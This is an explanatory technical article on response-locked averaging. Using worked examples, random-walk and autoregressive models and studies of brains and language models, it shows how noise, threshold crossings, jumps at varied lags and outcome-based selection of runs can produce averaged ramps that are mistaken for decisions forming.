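# Response-locked averaging: how noise can look like a decision building up before a model's output

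## What is response-locked averaging, and why is it read as a decision forming?

Response-locked averaging is a method for studying what happens before an event whose timing the experimenter does not control. The researcher records a signal many times, finds when the event occurs in each recording, aligns the recordings at that moment, and averages them. Neuroscientists use it to study brain activity before a person moves, and language model researchers use it to study a model's internal activity before it produces an answer or another output of interest.

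In both fields, the averaged curve often climbs towards the event, which looks like a decision forming. But signals that build up gradually, signals that jump, and noise can all produce the same climbing average.

### From activations to a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A run is one generation from one prompt, and corresponds to a trial in an experiment with people. To compute each token, the model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. Thousands of numbers per token are too many to plot readably, so researchers reduce them to one number per token. The sequence of these numbers over a run is called a trace.

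A projection is one way to do this. The researcher picks a direction in activation space and measures how far the activations lie along it. The direction often comes from comparing two conditions that lead to different behaviour, as in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026). The researcher averages the activations collected under each condition and subtracts one mean from the other. The projection is a number that can rise and fall. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the projection onto one direction rose from 2.5 at layer 18 to 12.3 at layer 23. That example follows a single token through the layers, whereas a trace as meant here stays at one layer and moves from token to token.

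Another way is to train a probe, a small classifier, to recognise a property from the activations, such as which of four options the model will choose. For a property with two values, researchers usually measure a probe's quality by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With more than two possible answers, researchers usually report accuracy, and a probe-accuracy curve plots the share of runs in which the probe picks the right answer at each point.

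Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, drew such curves for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from part of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. On multiple-choice questions that mainly need recall, the probes were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues read early success as a sign that the model already knows its final answer. Each point on such a curve is an average over runs, with each run counted as a hit or a miss. Accuracy that climbs from 40% to 80% may therefore mean that the evidence grew stronger in every run, or that it appeared all at once in a growing number of runs.

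In forced answering, which needs no probe, the researcher cuts the chain of thought short and makes the model answer at once. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) did this after every reasoning step, inserting a marker that closes the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, which the model then completed. This gives a sequence of answers for a single run, beginning with the one the model gives with no reasoning. A forced answer shows what the model would answer at the cut, which may differ from what it will answer later. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the answer an event-forecasting model gave without reasoning matched its most frequent unforced answer on 67% of test questions.

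### Computing the average

Suppose there are N runs, and write xᵢ(t) for the trace of run i at token t, counted from the end of the prompt. In each run the researcher finds the token Tᵢ at which the output occurs. Shifting every trace so that Tᵢ falls at time zero makes the runs comparable by lag, the number of tokens before the output. The response-locked average at lag ℓ is then

R(ℓ) = (1/N) · Σ xᵢ(Tᵢ − ℓ),

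where the sum runs over all runs. The prompt-locked average, which neuroscientists call stimulus-locked, leaves out the shift:

P(t) = (1/N) · Σ xᵢ(t).

Three invented runs show how much the shift can matter. Each has eight tokens, and the token where the output occurs is in bold.

| Token after the prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 4 | 2 | **6** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
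| Run B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | **6** | 4 | 1 |
| Run C | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | **6** |
| Prompt-locked average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Aligned to the prompt, the average is flat. Now the same numbers, shifted so that the three outputs share a column:

| Lag (tokens before the output) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 4 | 2 | **6** |
| Run B | 2 | 1 | 3 | **6** |
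| Run C | 1 | 1 | 4 | **6** |
| Response-locked average | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The average rises at every step. The table stops at lag 3 because run A has no earlier token, so any mean further back would include fewer runs.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, report a real curve of this shape. They trained a probe to read the final answer from the activations of Qwen3.5-4B, and aligned its accuracy to the token at which the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion. The probe was right in 18.2% of cases sixteen tokens before the answer, about chance. Its accuracy reached 39.3% four tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. They warn against reading such a peak as a decision, because a model's activations must carry whatever is needed to produce a name just before the model writes it.

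### Why researchers align to the output

Outputs come at unpredictable times. Suppose an event regularly happens ten tokens before the output, and the output falls at token 40 in one run and token 400 in another. A prompt-locked average spreads that event across hundreds of positions until it disappears. The same smearing occurs in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In *Odd-even oddball task*, a study in which people picked out target sounds and words, one positive wave looked smeared when the researchers aligned the trials to the stimulus, but gathered around the response when they aligned the same data to the response.

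Averaging also reduces noise. The standard argument, which *Aberrant Frequency Related Change-Detection Activity in Chronic Tinnitus* sets out for EEG, treats each recording as the sum of a fixed response and background activity, yᵢ = s + ηᵢ. The mean over N recordings is s plus the mean of the ηᵢ. If the background has mean zero and is independent from one recording to the next, its typical size in the average shrinks as 1/√N, so averaging a hundred recordings cuts it to a tenth. According to *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021), the slow signal it discusses is an order of magnitude weaker than the noise around it, so nobody would have seen it without averaging.

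The argument assumes, as *Single-trial ERP Quantification Using Neural Networks* states, that the response is consistent from trial to trial and that activity unrelated to the event is random. The second assumption is easy to defend when trials are aligned to a stimulus, because the experimenter chose when to present it, independently of the background activity. But when trials are aligned to the output, random fluctuations may help determine when the output comes. If they do, they are related to time zero, and averaging will preserve part of them.

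Autocorrelation then extends the effect backwards. A signal is autocorrelated when its value tends to resemble its value shortly before, as the temperature at noon resembles the temperature at eleven. If an autocorrelated fluctuation is high at the output, it was probably somewhat high a few tokens earlier too. Averaging over more runs makes the curve smoother but does not remove this effect.

### The start of the climb and the start of the decision

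It is easy to infer that a decision begins where a smooth, repeatable climb in the average begins. If the average leaves its baseline thirty tokens before the output, the model seems to have started deciding then. In brain research, this inference led to an argument about the readiness potential, the slow shift in averaged scalp recordings that precedes self-initiated movements. Schurger and colleagues call the view that the decision falls at the start of the climb an early-decision account, and the view that it falls close to the action a late-decision account.

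The prevailing models of choice describe noisy evidence that accumulates until it reaches a threshold, as Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*. This process should produce a signal that grows and then peaks around the response, so finding such a signal is some reason to think it reflects the accumulation. But Frömer and colleagues claim that activity triggered by the stimulus can produce the same shape when it is aligned to the response. O'Connell, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues (2025) reject the analysis behind that claim in *Regressing away common neural choice signals does not make them artifacts*.

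The word "decision" can also mean either any influence on the output, however weak, or commitment, a state after which the output will follow unless something intervenes. Studies of language models measure commitment in several ways. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) measures how often continuations restarted from a cut in the reasoning reach the original final answer. In *Concise-9B* (2026), the answer counts as fixed from the point after which every forced answer equals the final one, which researchers can locate only in hindsight. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) looks for the moment when the model's preference among a finite set of answers becomes stable. All of these measures are based on what would happen if the run continued or stopped at a given point. The height of an averaged curve doesn't show this, so a climb might reflect a weak influence long before there is any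 commitment.

The rival explanation is that the analysis itself produces the climb. A researcher learns Tᵢ only after the output has appeared, and keeps only stretches of activity that end in an output. Choosing time zero this way selects for whatever tends to accompany outputs, including fluctuations that were high by chance. On this view, the point where the average departs from its baseline need not correspond to an event in any single run.

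Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026), in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, use dieting to illustrate the problem. If we align many dieters' weight records to the day each person decided to diet, then average them, the curve will probably show weight gain beforehand. The gain is real and may well have influenced the decision, but nobody decided to diet on the day it started. A doctor's advice, the season or a friend's recommendation may have prompted the decision much later. The records also leave out everyone who gained the same weight and never dieted, so the gain is a poor guide to when, or whether, a particular person will start.

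### Three claims

A climbing response-locked average invites three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that the average climbs is about the mean at each lag, so the averaged plot is enough to establish it, given enough runs. It is true in the invented example, where the mean goes 1, 2, 3, 6.

The average cannot show whether individual runs contain a gradual rise, or ramp. Before the output in the example, run A goes up, down and up again, run B dips first, and run C stays level and then rises. None of them follows the path of the average. Schurger and colleagues raise the same doubt about the readiness potential, whose averaged shape could be a cleaned-up version of what happens in every trial or a product of the averaging.

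A steady climb in the average does not establish that the trace predicts the output. The average starts from the output and shows what the trace looked like beforehand, while predicting the output means starting from the trace and estimating how likely an output is to follow. In the example, the trace predicts poorly. In run C it stood at 5 at token 3, higher than in any run one token before its output, yet five more tokens passed before the output came. Pairing each of the three values at lag 1 (2, 3 and 4) with each of the twelve values before them gives 36 pairs. With ties counted as half, the lag-1 value is higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 22/36, or about 0.61. Three invented runs prove nothing about real models, but they show that a mean can climb steadily while the value just before the output remains hard to tell from earlier values.

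Also, neither of the last two claims implies the other. Every run might ramp up before its output but ramp up just as often when no output follows, so the ramp would predict little. Or each run might switch suddenly some tokens before the output, at a different lag each time. The switch would then predict the output very well, even though no run would contain a ramp.

Schurger and colleagues set a demanding test for whether the readiness potential predicts movement. The build-up must appear before individual movements, ideally at a fixed interval, and at no other time. The calculation above does not meet this test, because all twelve negative cases come from runs that went on to produce the output. A proper test needs a matched control, meaning stretches of activity with similar timing and context that were not followed by the output, but a response-locked average discards those stretches.

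## How does noise that crosses a threshold average into a ramp?

Suppose a trace moves at random, and the output appears the first time the trace reaches some level θ. Every run in the response-locked average then ends at θ, and every earlier value lies below θ, because a value that high would have triggered the output sooner. The average therefore rises towards the output, even though nothing pushes the traces upwards. How far back the rise reaches depends on autocorrelation, and we can calculate it for simple models of noise.

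### A random walk that stops at a level

In a random walk, each token adds an independent random step to the trace. Let the steps have mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let the trace start at zero. Whatever the trace's current value, its expected next change is zero.

The simplest walk moves up or down by 1 with equal probability. Working backwards from the output shows where the rise comes from (own arithmetic). One token before the output, the trace must be at θ − 1, since only an upward step can bring it to θ. Two tokens before, it must be at θ − 2, since the only alternative is θ, where the run would already have ended. Three tokens before, it is at either θ − 3 or θ − 1. A walk that starts at θ − 3 or lower visits θ − 3 six times on average before it reaches θ, and θ − 1 twice. From each position, one of the eight possible three-step sequences first reaches θ on its last step.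 The odds are therefore 3 to 1 in favour of θ − 3, and the mean gap below θ is 2.5. Four tokens before, the mean gap is 3.

For longer lags, a theorem by the mathematician David Williams gives the answer. *On the expectation of normalized Brownian functionals up to first hitting times* (Elie, Rosenbaum and Yor, 2013) states it for Brownian motion, which is what a random walk looks like when its steps are very small and frequent. If we run the path backwards from the moment it first reaches a level, the gap between the path and the level behaves like a three-dimensional Bessel process, which is the distance from the origin of a particle diffusing in three dimensions. Such a particle moves away from the origin and never returns, just as the reversed walk never returns to θ.

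Elie and colleagues also give the distribution of the squared distance at time 1, which is twice a gamma variable with parameter 3/2. It follows that the mean distance at time 1 is √(8/π), or about 1.60, and that it grows with the square root of time. For steps of size σ, the response-locked average at lag ℓ is then

R(ℓ) ≈ θ − σ√(8ℓ/π),

as long as ℓ is small compared with θ²/σ² (own arithmetic). With σ = 1 and θ = 20, this gives:

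| Lag (own arithmetic) | 64 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap below θ | 12.8 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Response-locked average | 7.2 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 20 |

The approximation is good even for steps as coarse as coin tosses, where the exact gaps at lags 4 and 16 are 3.0 and 6.3. The gap at lag 64 needs a small correction because about 1.2% of runs reach θ in fewer than 64 tokens and so have no value at that lag. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, leave such missing values out when they average simulated trials. Doing the same here changes the gap from 12.8 to 12.6.

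The averaged curve is steepest at the end and flatter earlier, so it could easily be mistaken for a decision that is speeding up. Each single run also rises, ending above all its earlier values, but it does so unsteadily. Over its last 64 tokens, a coin-toss run takes on average about 38 steps up and 26 down.

The rise is also visible only in hindsight. Sixty-four tokens before the output, the average is 12.8 below θ. A trace at that height, chosen without knowing what comes next, has only about an 11% chance of reaching θ within the next 64 tokens (own arithmetic).

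A trace with a real push towards θ produces a similar averaged ramp. *On the critical-subcritical moments of moments of random characteristic polynomials* (2020) states the version of the theorem for Brownian motion with a steady drift. Seen backwards from the crossing, the gap behaves like Brownian motion with the same drift that never falls below zero. If the drift is 0.1 per token and the walk starts far below θ, the mean gaps at lags 4, 16 and 64 are 3.2, 6.6 and 14.1 (own arithmetic), compared with 3.2, 6.4 and 12.8 without drift, even though the drift alone would lift a trace by 6.4 over 64 tokens. The two curves separate clearly only at lags of around σ²/drift² or more, which is 100 tokens here, so the last few dozen tokens of an averaged ramp reveal little about whether there was a real push.

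### Noise around a fixed mean

A random walk never forgets a step, so it can wander arbitrarily far. Many signals instead fluctuate around a fixed mean. The standard model is a first-order autoregressive signal,

xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + new noise,

where φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the current value that carries over to the next token. Let the noise be Gaussian, and measure x in standard deviations from its mean. Two values ℓ tokens apart then have a correlation of φ^ℓ.

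Suppose the output occurs at a token where x equals θ. Looking forwards from there, the expected value decays towards the mean as θφ^ℓ. For stationary Gaussian noise of this kind, the relation between two values is the same in both directions of time, so looking backwards gives

R(ℓ) = θφ^ℓ.

With autocorrelation φ = 0.95 and threshold θ = 2, the average is 0.26 at 40 steps before the output, 1.20 at 10 steps before it and 2 at the output (own arithmetic). White noise (φ = 0) averages zero at every step before the output, then jumps to 2 at the output. The ramp therefore comes from autocorrelation combined with aligning the traces at the output.

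Single runs follow this curve only loosely. At lag 10, the values have a mean of 1.20 and a standard deviation of 0.80, and about 7% of runs are below the long-run mean. At lag 40, about 40% of runs are below it.

Schurger and colleagues note that a ramp that decays gradually into the past has no principled starting point. A researcher might put the onset where the average first rises two standard errors above its baseline, but that point depends on the number of runs. For the autoregressive signal, it falls about 45 tokens before the output with 100 runs and about 90 tokens before it with 10,000 runs (own arithmetic). The noise is identical in both cases. The decision appears to start earlier with 10,000 runs only because the standard error is smaller, which makes a smaller rise detectable.

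This model is closely related to the leaky accumulator that neuroscientists have fitted to brain recordings. A leaky accumulator adds up its inputs and loses a fixed fraction of the total at each step. Without a constant input, its equation is the one above. When Bogler and colleagues removed the constant input and lowered the threshold, the average of their simulated trials still showed the typical ramp. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, simulated accumulators with autocorrelated input noise and aligned both the input and the accumulated total to the threshold crossing. The averaged input could then also ramp.

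### What changes when the trace must cross the level

So far, the output has occurred whenever x equals θ. If it occurs when x crosses θ from below, the trace must also have been under θ one token earlier, and this pulls the earlier values down. With φ = 0.95 and θ = 2:

| Lag (own arithmetic) | 40 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x equals 2 at the output | 0.26 | 1.20 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| x crosses 2 from below | 0.24 | 1.11 | 1.77 | 2.17 |

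The value at the output is above 2 because the trace moves in jumps and usually overshoots.

If the crossing must also be the first in the run, every earlier value has to be below θ. The average then falls more steeply from θ going back in time. Close to the crossing, it resembles the square-root curve of the random walk, because the pull back to the mean hardly matters over a few tokens. Far from the crossing, it settles slightly below the long-run mean, because runs that spent time at high values would probably have ended earlier. For white noise with θ = 2, the average is −0.06 at every lag before the output, so the curve is still flat until it spikes at the output.

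The mathematician David Slepian solved the crossing problem for smooth Gaussian noise in continuous time. *Machine Learning Assisted Orthonormal Basis Selection for Functional Data Analysis* (2021) lists the ingredients of his model, which are the covariance function r(t), a random variable with a Rayleigh distribution, and a leftover Gaussian process. In its standard form, the signal at time t from an upward crossing of level u is

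u·r(t) − A·r′(t) + Δ(t),

where A is the Rayleigh variable and gives the slope at the crossing, and Δ(t) has mean zero. The time unit makes the variance of the slope equal to 1, as it is for the signal.

Before the crossing, r(t) is rising towards its peak, so the middle term lowers the average. With r(t) = exp(−t²/2) and u = 2, the first term alone would give 1.21 one time unit before the crossing, but the average is 0.45 (own arithmetic). Even with u = 0, where the signal is only crossing its own mean, the average climbs from −0.76 one time unit before the crossing to 0 at the crossing.

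*Excess Power, Energy and Intensity of Stochastic Fields* (2020) describes Slepian's model as splitting the noise into an almost deterministic part near the crossing and a random part further away. So runs can look alike just before the output simply because they all cross the same level in the same direction.

### Outputs that occur by chance

Language models often have no sharp level that triggers an output. In ordinary sampling, the model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software draws a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose raising the trace by 1 adds β to the score of a rare output and leaves the other scores unchanged. The probability of that output at each token is then roughly proportional to exp(βx), where x is the trace's value. This is a soft threshold, since a high trace makes the output more likely but never guarantees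 it.

Let x again be autoregressive, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, where σ now describes the trace itself rather than its steps. Across all tokens, x follows a bell curve proportional to exp(−x²/2σ²). Across the tokens where the output occurs, each value counts in proportion to how likely it makes the output, so the curve becomes

exp(−x²/2σ²) · exp(βx).

Completing the square shows that this is another bell curve, with the same width but with its mean at βσ² instead of zero. Going back ℓ tokens multiplies this mean by φ^ℓ, so

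R(ℓ) = βσ²φ^ℓ (own arithmetic).

The calculation assumes that the output is rare. Otherwise, requiring that it has not yet occurred would lower the average of the earlier values, as it does for a first crossing.

With σ = 1, β = 1 and φ = 0.95, the average rises from 0.13 at lag 40 to 0.60 at lag 10 and 1.00 at the output. With β = 0.1, a rise of one standard deviation in the trace makes the output only about 10% likelier. The averaged ramp is then a tenth as high but has the same shape. With 10,000 runs the standard error is 0.01, so a peak of 0.1 would still be clearly visible.

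However, this trace would be almost useless for predicting the output. Comparing its value at the output with its value at an arbitrary token gives an AUC of only 0.53. With β = 1, the AUC is 0.76 (own arithmetic). Averaging more runs makes the ramp clearer in both cases but doesn't improve either AUC.

Sampling temperature also affects the height of the ramp. Sampling software divides all scores by the temperature before the draw, so halving the temperature doubles β. A researcher comparing two temperatures might therefore find a higher averaged ramp at the lower one, even if the traces fluctuate in the same way.

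A ramp of this kind still shows that the trace, or something that varies with it, is related to the output, because the average would be flat if β were zero. But the ramp's length depends only on φ. If it becomes visible forty tokens before the output, that may only mean that fluctuations in this trace take about that long to fade.

### What counts as noise in a language model

Brains are noisy even when nothing in the surroundings changes. A language model's network computes the same activations each time it is given the same weights and text, apart from small numerical errors, so its fluctuations must have another source.

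Sampling is one source of noise, because each sampled token becomes part of the input for all later tokens. Two runs from the same prompt therefore have identical activations until they sample different tokens, and after that their traces differ because their texts do. The trace behaves like autoregressive noise if each draw shifts it for only a few tokens, and more like a random walk if the shifts last and add up.

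Another source of noise is variation between runs that is unrelated to the output. Researchers often pool runs from many prompts, which may differ in topic, length, style and difficulty. Each of these differences can move a trace, and a researcher studying one output would treat them all as noise.

Numerical error matters mainly because it can change the text. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, software that serves many users may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it handles together. In one of its examples, such a difference changes the chosen word from "eggs" to "butter", and the rest of the text may then differ too.

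This can happen even in greedy decoding, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. Du and Khan (*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, 2026) ran the same models on the same prompts and hardware in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs, and a single changed token often altered everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a similar result for one reasoning model on mathematics problems. Over 90% of the model's outputs differed between system configurations in BF16, but only 2.2% did in the more precise 32-bit format.

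These changes occur where two tokens have almost equal scores. Du and Khan recomputed the model's last step more precisely in such close cases. Exact agreement rose by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of graphics processor, but the benefit disappeared when the system handled eight or more requests at once. If a researcher saves the text of each run and computes the activations afterwards, numerical error affects the trace mainly through its effect on the saved text and adds very little directly.

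Greedy decoding also has a sharp threshold. A token is output as soon as its score is higher than every other token's, so the relevant trace is its score minus the best competing score, and the threshold is zero. This is close to the crossing models above, whereas sampling is closer to the soft threshold. A trace from a middle layer is related to either threshold only indirectly, through the later layers.

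Sampled text can count as noise even when it influences the output. Suppose a model happens to write that option B looks stronger. This could raise a trace that tracks option B and also make B the more likely final answer, so the fluctuation is part of the reasoning. It is still noise in the sense that the model could have sampled different text. Averaging backwards from answers of B collects the runs in which the sampling favored B. The averaged ramp then shows how long such influences last, but not necessarily when any run became committed to B. Unlike noise in a brain, sampled text is recorded, so a researcher can check whether the ramp merely follows what the model has already written.

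### How long activations stay correlated

The length of a noise ramp depends on how long a trace stays correlated with itself, which several studies have measured for language models. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, compared the activations at the last token of a text with those at earlier tokens, in five open models with between 160 million and 9 billion parameters. For each model, they used 500 text samples and subtracted the average activation at each position. In the shallowest layers, the similarity faded within a few tokens. In the deepest layers, it fell to a plateau that extended across the whole text.

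Cagnetta and Acevedo show that the plateau, which looks like very long memory, is a constant offset. Each text has its own average activation, which all its tokens share. The plateau disappeared when they subtracted that average. Shuffling the order of the activations within each text removed the decay but left the plateau.

An offset and a fading fluctuation affect the response-locked average differently. Suppose a trace is the sum of an offset that stays constant within each run, with variance σ_b², and an autoregressive fluctuation with variance σ_a². With a soft threshold, the average becomes

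R(ℓ) = β(σ_b² + σ_a²φ^ℓ) (own arithmetic).

The offset raises the whole curve by the same amount, and only the fluctuation produces a ramp. If the offset accounts for 30% of the variance, with β = 1, φ = 0.95 and a total variance of 1, the average is 0.39 at lag 40, 0.72 at lag 10 and 1.00 at the output. Further back, it approaches 0.30 rather than zero. A researcher who subtracts the earliest part of the window as a baseline would remove the lasting difference between runs and see only the ramp.

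These measurements cover whole activation vectors, while a trace follows a single direction, which may change much faster or slower. Sparse autoencoders give some idea of the range. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any token. Cagnetta and Acevedo counted how many tokens in a row a feature stayed active. For the thousand most active features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, the mean run rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper layers. Shuffling the tokens within each text reduced it to between 1.1 and 1.3. A few features stayed active for tens of tokens.

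Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature learn its own timescale. Their method keeps a running state for each feature,

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ,

where aₜ is the feature's activation at the current token. This is the autoregressive equation again, with λ in the place of φ and the activation in the place of the noise. Most features learned small values of λ and followed the current token closely. A small minority learned high values and carried information about the wider context, such as the subject of the text.

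Luo and colleagues also tested ordinary sparse autoencoders, which have no built-in timescale. For every token where a feature was active, they measured how much the later activations still lay along that feature's direction. This signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences made of sentences from different documents, so part of the persistence comes from the continuity of the text.

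A researcher looking for a direction related to a coming answer or refusal may well pick one that changes slowly, because such a property probably concerns the whole context rather than the current word. Slowly changing traces are also the ones in which noise produces the longest ramps.

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured some correlation between tokens in a small network before it had been trained. Each layer of an untrained network gives almost equal attention to all earlier tokens, so two tokens that share much of their context receive partly the same average. Training removed this uniform component in their network, but its presence before training shows that correlated activations need not reflect a lasting thought or plan.

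The autoregressive model also simplifies by assuming that the correlation depends only on the lag. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B it also depends on the position in the text. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. A single value of φ will therefore rarely describe a whole real trace.

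All of these studies used existing text, such as web pages and encyclopedia articles. The correlations may differ when a model reads its own chain of thought, which might keep returning to the same question for thousands of tokens. So a researcher who wants to know how long a ramp from noise could last has to measure the trace's autocorrelation in the kind of run being studied.

If the trace is stationary and Gaussian and the output depends only on its current value, the response-locked average must have the same shape as the trace's autocorrelation function (own arithmetic). To test this, the researcher can estimate the function from stretches far from any output, scale it to the height of the average at time zero, and plot the two together. If they match, ordinary fluctuations are enough to explain the ramp. If the average starts to rise much earlier than the scaled function, something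 else is needed, such as a trend over each run or a delayed influence on the output.

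## How can sudden or flat runs average into a ramp?

Even without noise, the average across runs can rise smoothly towards the output when each run either jumps once or stays flat throughout. The shape of the average then depends on when the jumps happen and which runs contribute at each lag.

### A jump at a different lag in each run

Suppose a score jumps by A at some token before the output and stays at the new level. Let D be the number of tokens between the jump and the output, and let D vary from run to run. At lag s, the runs that have already jumped are those with D ≥ s, so the average has risen by

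A · P(D ≥ s).

If A = 1 and D is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 50, the average rises by 0.02 per token, from 0.02 at lag 50 to 1 at lag 1 (own arithmetic). This is a straight ramp, although no single run contains one. The ramp starts at lag 50, where the earliest jumps happen, but half of the runs jump in the last 25 tokens. A researcher who dated the decision to the start of the ramp would be at least 25 tokens too early for those runs.

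Other distributions of the delay produce other shapes. If the delays cluster around 25 tokens, the average is S-shaped. If P(D ≥ s) = 0.95^s and A = 2, the average is 0.26 at lag 40, 1.20 at lag 10 and 2 at the output. Autoregressive noise with φ = 0.95 produces exactly the same curve when the output occurs at a value of 2. But at lag 10, 60% of the jumping runs are at 2 and 40% are at 0, while the values of the noisy runs form a bell curve around 1.20 (own arithmetic). A histogram of the values at a middle lag would therefore distinguish jumps from autoregressive noise, if the jump is large compared with any noise in the trace.

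Averaging distorts brief events more. If the score rises by 1 for only five tokens, and the start of the rise varies over a range of 50 tokens, the average shows a low plateau of about 0.1. *Assessing the influence of latency variability on EEG classifiers* points out that averaged brain recordings can differ between two conditions because the responses differ in timing, size, or both. Similarly, one model may have a steeper averaged ramp than another only because its jumps come at more regular lags.

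Psychologists encountered this problem in learning curves. *Slow or sudden* traces warnings about it to the 1930s, when Krechevsky argued that only studying individual animals gives valid information about their behaviour. According to *Revisiting Hebb*, almost every experiment on how people learn a repeated list shows gradual improvement in the group average, but this does not guarantee that any one person improved gradually.

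Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners whose accuracy jumped from about 50% to nearly 100%, each at a different point in the task. When they averaged the learners' accuracy from the start of the task, it rose gradually. When they instead aligned each learner to the start of a long run of blocks with at least 83% correct, the jump reappeared. They aligned data from people learning a rule in the same way, and accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points from one six-trial block to the next.

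Aligning to the jump, however, creates a selection effect like the one at a threshold crossing. The block just before the good run must have scored below 83%, since otherwise the run would have started earlier, and every block in the run must have scored above it. A learner whose true accuracy is always 75% would therefore seem to jump from 59% to 89% (own arithmetic). Smith and Ell simulated 676 learners to check the size of this distortion. It was negligible at the accuracies people actually showed, about 55% before the jump and 96% after, because someone at 55% seldom reaches 83% by luck. A researcher who realigns a model's traces to their largest jumps needs a similar check, because even a trace of pure noise has a largest jump.

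### Selecting runs by how they end

Suppose the trace is a forecast p of some outcome, such as the probability that the model will answer B. The forecast is calibrated if, among runs where it equals p, the outcome occurs in a fraction p of them. If so, its mean over all runs stays at its starting value p₀.

The mean over runs that ended in the outcome behaves differently. A run at 0.6 is three times as likely to end there as a run at 0.2, so it is three times as likely to be in the selected group. Each value of p counts with weight p/p₀, and the selected mean is

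E[p²]/p₀,

where E is the average over all runs.

Suppose each run is 100 tokens long. The forecast starts at 0.2, then jumps to 0 or 1 and stays there. The jump is equally likely to happen at any token, and one run in five jumps to 1.

| Tokens after the prompt (own arithmetic) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that end in the outcome | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
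| Runs that do not | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| All runs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The selected average climbs in a straight line, although every run in it is flat apart from one jump. The table counts tokens from the prompt, so aligning runs to the prompt does not remove the ramp.

Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove the general result with two characters. Alice forecasts an event from the evidence she receives, and Carroll already knows that the event is true. Alice expects her next forecast to equal her current one on average, while Carroll expects it to be higher unless the evidence is completely uninformative. They note that this result seems not to be widely known, though it had already been published. A 2022 companion paper with the same main title extends it to a series of observations, each of which raises the expected belief in whatever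 is true.

The selected mean never falls because a forecaster who makes full use of the evidence cannot predict the direction of the next change. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use it in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* to show that the expected squared change in p equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). Since the mean of p is constant, the expected squared change also equals the rise in E[p²]. The selected average therefore climbs at each token by the mean squared change divided by p₀ (own arithmetic). Rises and falls in p both add to the climb because squaring removes their sign.

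In one of their examples, a politician must get through three weeks without a gaffe to win, and the chance of a gaffe is 1/2 each week. The forecast of a win starts at 1/8. In the winning case it rises to 1/4, 1/2 and then 1, but the average over all cases stays at 1/8 every week. The single winning run really does rise steadily here, but a run that ends in a gaffe in the third week looks the same until then, so the rise doesn't show that the politician was bound to win.

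The average forecast can fall if we select runs by an event other than the one being forecast. In Hart and Rinott's three-state example, Alice forecasts the probability that one of two states is true, starting at 0.667. After one signal, her expected forecast is 0.685 if either state is true, but 0.657 if a particular one of them is true (own arithmetic). Likewise, the curve might fall if a researcher tracks the probability of any refusal but averages only the runs with one kind of refusal.

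Selection can also happen when no runs are left out. Suppose a question has four options, and every run starts with a probability of 0.25 for each and later jumps to certainty about one of them. If the researcher plots the probability of each run's final answer, the average over all runs climbs from 0.25 to 1. The average probability of any fixed option, such as B, can stay at 0.25 throughout. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) and *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) both track the probability of the model's own final answer, so part of any climb in their averages may come from choosing to plot that answer.

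Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a measure that is calibrated almost by definition. They cut mathematical solutions by Qwen3 models after each reasoning step and let the model complete the text 50 times from each cut. The share of completions that reached the original final answer estimates how likely that answer was at that point. The completions come from the same process as the original run, so this share, averaged over runs, has to climb, whatever shape the individual runs take.

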